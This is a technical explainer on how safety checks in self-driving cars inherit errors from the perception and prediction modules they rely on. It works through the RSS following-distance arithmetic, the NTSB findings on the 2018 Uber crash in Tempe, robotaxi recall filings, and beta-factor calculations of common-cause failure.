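# Safety checks that trust another module's output: how perception and prediction errors pass through, and what to do about it

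## How a safety check comes to depend on another module

In a robot or self-driving car, a safety check decides whether a planned action may go ahead. It might test a planned path against the positions of nearby cars, or calculate whether the vehicle could still stop in time if the car ahead braked. Both tests need a description of the surroundings, which in many designs comes from the same perception software that feeds the planner. If that software gets a car's position wrong, the planner uses the wrong position to choose a path, and the check compares the path with the same wrong position and approves it.

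### From sensor to actuator

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, divide the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. A conventional modular car splits these stages further, and data passes through them in one direction:

1. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw data.
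2. Perception software, now mostly neural networks, turns the raw data into a state estimate: a list of objects with their positions, speeds and types, along with lanes and traffic signals.
3. Prediction extends that list a few seconds into the future.
4. The planner proposes a trajectory, meaning a path and the speed along it.
5. The safety check approves, refuses or changes the proposal.
6. Actuators turn the wheels and apply the brakes.

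Each stage passes on much less than it receives. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that planners in such pipelines may work from delayed or coarsened summaries that leave out information in the sensor data. A check near the end of the pipeline has the same limitation. By then the camera image has been reduced to an entry such as "car, same lane, 38 m ahead, 22 m/s", and nothing in the entry shows whether it is correct.

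Some companies have moved away from this layout. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which take in raw sensor data and output steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But Guan and colleagues find that many end-to-end systems still compute intermediate results, such as occupancy maps and object data, which a safety check can read. NVIDIA (2025) depicts its Halos safety system as an end-to-end model beside a complete perception, prediction and planning stack, with "safety guardrails" that send either the model's validated plan or a fallback plan to the controls.

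Waymo's driverless taxis have a separate onboard validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the objects and semantic attributes its driving model produces make safety validation on the road possible, and that the same model's decoder outputs signals for validating trajectories. So the layer is separate from the planner, but at least some of its input seems to come from the model it checks. Neither post states how much perception the layer has of its own.

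### Four forms of check

Engineers use the names for safety checks loosely. Four forms cover most of them.

A gate either accepts or rejects a plan. Guan and colleagues describe a monitor that rejects a plan if it leaves the drivable area, breaks the speed limit, departs from the route or lets the time to collision fall below a threshold. Such a gate uses the plan, the map and the current list of objects with their speeds.

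A safety filter replaces unsafe commands with safe ones. The simplest version described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) leaves commands unchanged while the system is well inside a set of safe states, and switches to a safety controller at the boundary. A predictive filter accepts a command only if the system would still have a backup trajectory afterwards that obeys all the limits and ends in a safe state. Both need a model of how the vehicle moves and an estimate of its current state. *Physical AI* adds that the estimate must be up to date and have justified uncertainty bounds.

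*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that turns five traffic-safety rules into numerical limits on the controls of a car driven by an end-to-end system. The collision rule covers any object on the planned path and takes its inputs from two channels. The first detects familiar kinds of object by camera and adds their speed from radar. The second uses radar alone to detect any solid object, including animals and debris that the camera network was not trained to classify.

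A verifier applies a formally stated rule, and a proof backs its verdict. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifier as a function Ver(*x*, *a*), where *x* is the state and *a* the proposed action, and assumes that the action is safe in state *x* whenever the function returns "true". In a moving car the function receives only an estimate of *x*, so an error in the estimate can make the verdict wrong for the actual road even when the verifier applies its rule correctly.

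Many planners also test for collisions themselves while they choose a path. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes how UniAD, an influential end-to-end system, finishes with an optimizer that pushes waypoints away from where the system predicts other objects will be. This test depends directly on predictions from the same system whose plan it corrects. Benchmark scores can hide this dependence. The leading rule-based and hybrid planners on nuPlan, a standard planning benchmark, receive ground-truth perception, so their results don't show how their collision tests behave when perception is wrong.

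### Why the check is small, and what its proof covers

Designers add a safety check because they can prove little about the system it checks, and testing alone takes too long. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, cites an estimate that a fleet must drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles, so that distance is achievable. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a rate a thousand times lower than the human one, which raises the requirement to about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software restarts the count.

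The alternative is formal proof, which takes a lot of work. Chow and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years. A perception network doesn't even have a specification to prove it against. Engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian.

If a small check can stop every dangerous action, then only the check and the things it relies on need proof. Chow and colleagues call that part of a system its trusted base. They point to the Boeing 777, which runs a complex main controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The Simplex architecture generalizes this design. A high-performance controller runs until the system nears the edge of the region from which a simple, verified controller can recover, and then the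 simple one takes over. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, shows how a driving rule fits this architecture. The rule's distance condition determines when to switch, and the simple controller carries out the braking that the rule prescribes.

Simplex works well when the controller is the complicated part. In a self-driving car, however, the complicated part is perception, and both Simplex controllers depend on its output. The trusted base therefore includes a large neural network, and seems small only if that network isn't counted. Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards prohibit unverifiable machine-learning output in the safety layer, because a function that depends on another may inherit its faults.

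Chow and colleagues doubt that a conventional monitor can avoid the problem. They argue that it needs sophisticated perception to stop for every real danger without braking for imaginary ones, and that such perception is too complex to verify. *Perception Simplex* (2022) is a partial counterexample, with a safety layer that has its own verifiable obstacle detector. However, the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the layer's only response is a full stop. Waymo, by contrast, calls its validation layer "AI-based", so these checks are not always small or provable.

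Where a proof does exist, its guarantee is conditional on the inputs meeting stated assumptions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a clear example. Let *R* be a set of safe states, and let *f* give the next state from the current state and a control command. The paper assumes a perfect perception function *h*\* and a matching controller *g*\* such that, for every state *x* in *R*, the next state *f*(*x*, *g*\*(*h*\*(*x*))) is also in *R*. A car that starts in *R* therefore stays in *R*. With the real network *h* in place of *h*\*, the argument fails at the first step where the two differ enough to produce a command that takes the car out of *R*. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the assumption of perfect perception with an error bound that holds with a stated probability. This assumption is easier to meet, but the guarantee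 still depends on it.

### A correct rule with a wrong input

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the company Mobileye, contains a rule simple enough to work through by hand. One car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case that the rule allows for, the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still accelerating, and the follower then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision the follower needs a gap of at least

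$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | speed of the following (own) car | 20 m/s | the car's own speed sensors |
| $v_f$ | speed of the lead car | 20 m/s | perception |
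| $\rho$ | response time before the own car brakes | 0.5 s | fixed in advance |
| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | hardest acceleration of the own car during that time | 2 m/s² | fixed in advance |
| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | least braking the own car then applies | 4 m/s² | fixed in advance |
| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | hardest braking of the lead car | 8 m/s² | fixed in advance |

The actual gap, which the check compares with $d_{\min}$, also comes from perception.

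With these values the follower covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, 65.4 m in all. The lead car stops in 25 m. The required gap is the difference, about 40.4 m.

Now suppose the real gap is 38 m, which is too short. Perception measures the gap correctly but reports the lead car's speed as 22 m/s. This raises the lead car's calculated stopping distance to 30.25 m and lowers the required gap to 35.1 m, so the check approves. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does exactly what the rule permits, the follower needs 65.4 m to stop but has only 63 m. It hits the stationary car at about 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h. The arithmetic and the theorem behind it were correct, but the verdict was false-safe, meaning that the check approved an action that was dangerous in the real situation.

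The crash is mild, and braking at 4.2 m/s² instead of 4 would have prevented it. But an error less than half as large would still have got the 38 m gap approved, since that takes an overestimate of only 0.93 m/s, or under 5%. The effect also grows with speed. Each extra metre per second in the lead car's reported speed shortens the required gap by about 2.5 m at 20 m/s, and by 3.75 m at 30 m/s.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect reasonable measurement errors to cause few dangerous mistakes, because a car that drives for comfort mostly stays well clear of the minimum distance. That is plausible for ordinary traffic, but the planner sets this comfortable margin using the same speed of 22 m/s as the check. The check also matters most when the margin is already gone.

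The proof requires more than an accurate state estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the lead car brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) adds that icy slopes and worn brakes can leave the rear car with less braking than the formula assumes. The paper also identifies a case that the formula misses. When the rear car has the better brakes, the two cars can collide partway through braking even though their calculated stopping points are safely apart. This problem does not arise in the example, where the lead car brakes better. The paper also argues that no proof about a real car can be perfect, because sensor noise always leaves some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash.

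### Wrong verdicts and the errors behind them

A check can also err in the other direction, by raising a false alarm. If perception reports the lead car's speed as 18 m/s, the required gap rises to 45.1 m, and the check intervenes at a real gap of 42 m, which was safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a missed danger a "safety-critic miss" and a false alarm a "safety-critic ghost". They consider ghosts dangerous too, because braking hard at speed for no reason endangers a car that has another close behind it.

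Reducing a monitor's false alarms usually makes it miss more hazards, and vice versa. Chow and colleagues imagine a simple lidar monitor in falling snow. If it brakes when 10% of the laser points come back from nearby, snowflakes can trigger it, and it still misses a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. Raising the threshold to 90% stops the snow from triggering it but makes it miss far more. Guan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for checks on learned planners, where a strict monitor can leave the car stuck in traffic and a lax one adds little protection. They want developers to publish how often a check intervenes and how that affects the car's progress, because readers can't learn either from a statement that the system has a safety layer.

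Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of perception error. An RSS check applies the rule to each surrounding car separately and uses the strictest resulting limit, which determines how these errors affect the check.

- A missed object contributes no limit, so the outcome can only become looser. The distance formula never runs for a car that is not on the list.
- A ghost object adds a limit, so the outcome can only become tighter.
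- A wrong measurement of position or speed can push the verdict either way, as the figures of 22 and 18 m/s did.
- A wrong meaning, such as the wrong colour for a traffic light, can cause the check to apply the wrong rule or none.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately if the vehicle is in its lane, but does not need to brake hard if the vehicle is at the roadside. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, an error of less than 3.5% of the distance. A perception system can therefore have high average accuracy and still misjudge whether the vehicle is in the lane.

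Any of these errors can be accidental or caused by an attacker. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which presents a safety filter for systems under attack, uses separate mathematical terms for the strength of the attack and for ordinary estimation error, and its guarantee holds only if both are small enough. The distinction matters for testing because engineers can measure how often accidental errors occur. In the following example, an unbiased speed error would produce false alarms as well as false-safe verdicts, but an attacker needs only to cause an error of 0.93 m/s in the harmful direction when the gap is short. Bansal and colleagues cite a demonstration that changing a single pixel can drastically alter a network's output. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to outvote sensing errors with several independently built subsystems, but their calculation assumes that the subsystems seldom fail together,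 and an attacker can try to make them fail together.

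## Listing what the check takes on trust

A perception error reaches a safety check only through the values that the check reads, so an assessment begins by listing those values. The RSS check in the worked example read only two values from perception, but a check in a real vehicle reads many more. Some of them determine which objects the check's formula applies to, so they never appear in the formula itself.

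### Four questions for each value

The list should come from the running code, since a design document may leave out filters and default values. For each value that the check reads, the engineer answers four questions:

1. Which module produced the value? The answer has to go back through every earlier stage to a sensor, a stored map, a fixed setting or a person.
2. What else uses that module's output? The planner is the most important user to look for.
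3. Which wrong value would give a false-safe verdict?
4. Would anything contradict the wrong value early enough, and would the vehicle then act differently?

The own car's speed in the RSS example shows why inputs have to be traced so far back. It comes from the car's speed sensors and looks unrelated to perception. A low reading is dangerous because it shortens the required gap, by 5.6 m if the sensors read 19 m/s instead of the true 20 m/s. But radar measures the lead car's speed relative to the own car, and perception software may add the own car's speed to get the lead car's speed over the ground. One faulty sensor then makes both speeds 1 m/s too low. The errors partly cancel, so the required gap shrinks by 3.2 m rather than 5.6 m. An engineer who had listed the two speeds as independent would miss the shared error.

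A label such as "bicycle" can't be too high or too low, so the engineer can instead run the check once with each possible label and record which ones lead to approval. The engineer can also easily overestimate what would contradict an error. The check can't compare three sensors if the software merges their data first, and a disagreement that is only logged doesn't affect how the vehicle drives.

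Seven kinds of value are easy to leave off the list, mostly because they don't look like measurements:

- An object's class may determine how the software expects it to move, or exempt it from the collision test altogether.
- Its tracking history is the set of earlier positions that the software has linked to the same object. Without that history, a moving object can look stationary.
- Its predicted path is a guess about the future, but a collision test treats it in the same way as a measured position.
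- A severity or cost label estimates how bad it would be to hit the object. A low value can let the car drive over a plastic bag, or into something solid.
- Map data may be out of date or incomplete.
- A module's confidence in its own output comes from the same module, so both can be wrong together.
- An answer from remote staff enters the software as one more input, and people make mistakes too.

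### What the software calculated in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the software's calculations from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before.

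The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to track each object and classify it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's tracking history and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's plan or began an emergency response. This comparison of paths was the safety check, and it used the same predictions as the planner.

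Two design choices made the comparison fragile. The software stopped using an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. It also assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
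| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
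| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends, an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | No new class | The operator takes the steering wheel |

After most changes in the woman's classification, the software treated her as a new object with no tracking history and predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle there would. Neither prediction put her in front of the Volvo, although she was walking towards its lane.

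When the software first detected her, the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away and traveling at 44 mph. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 40 m, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking.

Even if the software had classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if there was a crosswalk nearby. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Uber had reason to expect such crossings. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB found that the company trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks.

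### Which safeguard each value defeated

Because the path prediction was wrong, the collision test missed the coming collision for more than four seconds. The same error made the first plan to avoid the woman unworkable. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to pass her on the right, which could work only if she was stationary. She was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

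Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. That concern was reasonable. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported that one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may make technical sense in a system under development, but it objected to the rule Uber combined with it. After the one-second delay, the software would brake to its limit only if that could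 still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

The software therefore also relied on the braking limit without checking it. Assuming weak brakes is normally cautious, as in the RSS formula, but here a lower limit made more collisions count as unavoidable, and in those cases the software did not brake hard. Tempe police determined that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

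Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. That might have improved the woman's chance of surviving, but the car had lost far more braking time in the 4.4 seconds when the software detected no conflict.

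The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking used its own radar and camera, so it might have braked despite the wrong prediction. Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These are best-case results because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

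The operator was the last safeguard, and the design relied on her paying attention. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

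The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash because it assessed risk inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively and lacked measures against complacency. It attributed these failures to a poor safety culture. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator's face, but managers rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB also cited as contributing factors the pedestrian, who crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona, which did not oversee testing sufficiently.

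Uber later removed several of these dependencies. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. The company also put a second operator back in the car and left the Volvo system switched on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

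### Faulty values in robotaxi recalls

Recall filings can add to the list when the company identifies the value that was wrong. Companies write these filings and submit them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, usually describing the fault in a few sentences. No company in the cases below says whether a separate safety check approved the manoeuvre, so the filings are evidence about bad inputs but not about particular checks.

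In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have incorrectly predicted how a vehicle towed in this way would move. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. They show that a second car running the same software does not provide independent evidence, because it can make the same mistake about the same object.

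In a Zoox case, the confidence was wrong as well. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a fault that could occur above 40 mph when another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path that left no time to avoid a collision. This caused a collision without injuries in Las Vegas in April 2025. A check that adds a margin only when confidence is low would not have helped. Wrongly predicting that a car will pull out is dangerous if the robotaxi plans to use the space the car is expected to leave, even though the error seems cautious.

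The utility pole that a Waymo car hit in a Phoenix alley in May 2024 involved a severity label and a map. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists the conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
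- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car keep away.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests that it estimates the harm a collision would cause. If so, the car may have detected the pole and still treated it as safe to hit. A hard edge on the map would have conflicted with the score. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

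A list can also go out of date. Waymo's software has long had a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting correctly for a school bus was in the bus's way. The feature failed because its input had changed, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. An engineer who changes a prediction module needs to know everything that uses its output, so the list should record this.

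Sometimes the error is a missing value. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes software that could stop detecting a person lying right beside a stopped or barely moving robotaxi before the vehicle set off. In San Francisco in May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a vehicle that drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, which the software may not detect, and then braked hard. Visibility therefore belongs on the list even when the check has no input for it, because such a check in effect assumes a clear view.

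Waymo's two recalls over closed freeway lanes are harder to use. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize a construction zone. Only the second explanation identifies a faulty value. It fits six events in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs they had not recognized. Waymo leaves both explanations open for seven cars that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area in May.

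Waymo updated its software in June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled 4,488 vehicles in November after eleven more closed-lane incidents, none of which caused a collision or injury. Three of the eleven happened on 9 November, days after another software update meant to reduce the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official wording, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both a wrong value and a wrong response. Waymo has taken its cars off freeways while it works on a fix.

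The two faults need different repairs. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In that case the detection is correct, so a second flood sensor would not fix the response.

### Answers from remote staff

The changed predictions may not explain all of Waymo's problems with school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and more followed after Waymo installed the fix.

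In one case in Austin in January 2026, the car did stop for the bus. The NTSB reports that it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car then resumed its trip, passing the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The investigation is still open, and the NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

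Such an answer needs its own row in the list. The agent presumably based it on images from the car, so a poor camera view could mislead both the software and the agent. The dangerous error is a wrong "No". The extended stop arms contradicted that answer, but the car moved anyway. The question is also poorly worded because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that it is another vehicle or that its lights are off. With two separate questions, the software could compare each answer with its own detections.

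Companies are giving remote staff more of this work. Waymo's June remedy for closed freeways included more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. A remote worker guided the Zoox vehicle as it reversed out of the smoke.

### The completed list for the Tempe car

The table applies the four questions to Uber's software as it was on the night of the crash. The source of the crosswalk data is inferred from the NTSB's description of the route map. Tracking history, typical goal and predicted path all depended on the object's class, so one unstable classification could corrupt four of the seven rows. Evidence against most of the wrong values existed in the car or the company but did not reach the software in time to change what the car did.

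| Value | Produced by | Also used by | Dangerous error | What could have contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | Classifier using merged lidar, radar and camera data | Path prediction, and through it the planner | A person on foot classed as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" | The repeated changes of class, which triggered no warning |
| Tracking history | Object tracker | Path prediction, and through it the planner | No history for a moving object | Her earlier positions, which the software had recorded but no longer used |
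| Typical goal | Rule based on class and location | Path prediction, and through it the planner | No goal, or travel along the lane, for someone crossing it | Her measured movement, but only if the software had kept classifying her as a pedestrian |
| Crosswalk location | Probably the stored route map | Rule that sets a pedestrian's goal | "No crosswalk here" treated as "nobody will cross here" | Operators' experience of people crossing elsewhere |
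| Predicted path | Prediction software | Planner | Stationary or in the next lane, when she was walking into the car's lane | The Volvo's own emergency braking, which was switched off |
| Braking limits | Fixed settings of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | Emergency response | Limits so low that an avoidable collision counts as unavoidable | Measurements of the car's real braking ability |
| Operator's attention | Assumed by the design | Emergency response, including the one-second delay | Assumed to be watching the road while looking down | The camera facing her, whose video managers rarely reviewed |

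## Calculating the risk when the planner and the check share an error

In the Tempe car, one unstable classification caused errors in both the planner and the collision test. Finding such a dependence doesn't show how much risk it adds. Multiplying the planner's failure rate by the check's can give a risk estimate that is far too low.

### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Take some invented figures. The planner makes a dangerous mistake of its own at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and the check misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan gets through at 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Now add a perception error that occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour and misleads both. The check gives no protection against it, so its whole rate goes into the total:

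$$10^{-5} + 10^{-4}\times 10^{-3} = 1.01\times 10^{-5}\ \text{per hour}$$

That is about once in 99,000 hours, a hundred times the rate given by the multiplication. A new planner that errs a tenth as often would lower the total by less than 1%, whereas halving the rate of the perception error would almost halve the total.

The example also shows how a test can overstate the check's reliability. An engineer who tests the check with dangerous plans and correct perception will measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. On the road, dangerous plans arise at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and get through the check at a rate of 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the check misses about 1 in 11.

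Perception errors don't always matter this much. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) gives the driving policy a higher failure rate when perception has failed, and finds that the higher rate has little effect on safety because perception seldom fails. Perception errors also matter little in the invented car without its check, where they cause only 9% of the dangerous plans. The check removes nearly all the other dangerous plans, so perception errors account for 99% of the remaining risk.

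The rate of 10⁻⁵ must include only errors that could cause a crash. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) multiplies the rate of each of two types of perception error by the frequency of the traffic situations that make it dangerous, then adds the products. For example, perception might miss a car once in 100 hours, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is a car the vehicle must brake for. This multiplication can also give the wrong rate, because the error and the dangerous situation tend to occur together in some conditions. Heavy rain, for instance, makes missed cars more likely and also lengthens braking distances.

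### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually handle shared failures with Fleming's beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The model splits the failure rate λ of each redundant component into an independent part and a common-cause part that disables the whole group:

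$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{ind}} + \lambda_{\text{ccf}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_{\text{ccf}}}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the check in the example now has its own perception channel, and each channel errs at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A fraction β of these errors affects both channels, and the check misses the resulting unsafe plans. The rest of the errors in the planner's channel affect only the planner, and the check misses 1 in 1,000 of the resulting plans. The total is 10⁻⁷ + β × 10⁻⁵ + (1 − β) × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

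| β | Dangerous plans that get through, per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 million hours |
| 1% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 million hours |
| 5% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 million hours |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 900,000 hours |
| 20% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 470,000 hours |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 hours |
| 100% (one shared channel) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,000 hours |

The second channel helps at every value below 100%, but above 1% the shared errors are again the largest part of the risk. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. Two perception channels on one car always share an environment, so even 10% may be too low for them.

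*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about the common-cause part. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital controls in nuclear plants, offers a more systematic way to judge that part. Its method identifies "coupling factors", the conditions that let one cause affect several components, and gives each group of coupled components its own beta. For two perception channels, an engineer could estimate separate betas for weather, training data, labels and maps. If each were 2%, the total would be 8%. These estimates would still be judgements, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several values and see whether the conclusion changes.

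### Mobileye's argument for separate sensing systems

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use subsystems with nearly independent errors to make very low error rates testable. They want fewer than 10⁻⁹ safety-critical sensing mistakes per hour, which would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving to verify directly. They instead propose building three sensing subsystems independently, on different technologies, and taking a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at the same time, either a miss (an undetected danger) or a ghost (a false one).

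The argument doesn't require complete independence. It calls two random events *r*₁ and *r*₂, here the mistakes of two subsystems, "one side *c*-approximate independent" if

$$P[r_1 \wedge r_2] \le c\,P[r_1]\,P[r_2]$$

With *c* = 1, the mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance, and with *c* = 10, they may coincide up to ten times as often. The condition sets only an upper limit because mistakes that coincide less often than chance do no harm.

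If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *p*, both subsystems in any one of the three pairs miss it with probability at most *cp*², so the vote misses it with probability at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6*cp*². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem separately reduces the number of examples needed for a target of 10⁻⁹ from 10⁹ to on the order of 10⁵.

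These figures leave little room for shared errors. With *p* = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 6*c* × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target only if *c* is below about 1.7. If just 1% of each subsystem's mistakes have a cause that also makes another subsystem fail, the two fail together with probability 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. That makes *c* about 1,000 and raises the limit to 6 × 10⁻⁷. If each subsystem made a tenth as many mistakes and 1% of them were still shared, *c* would rise to 10,000.

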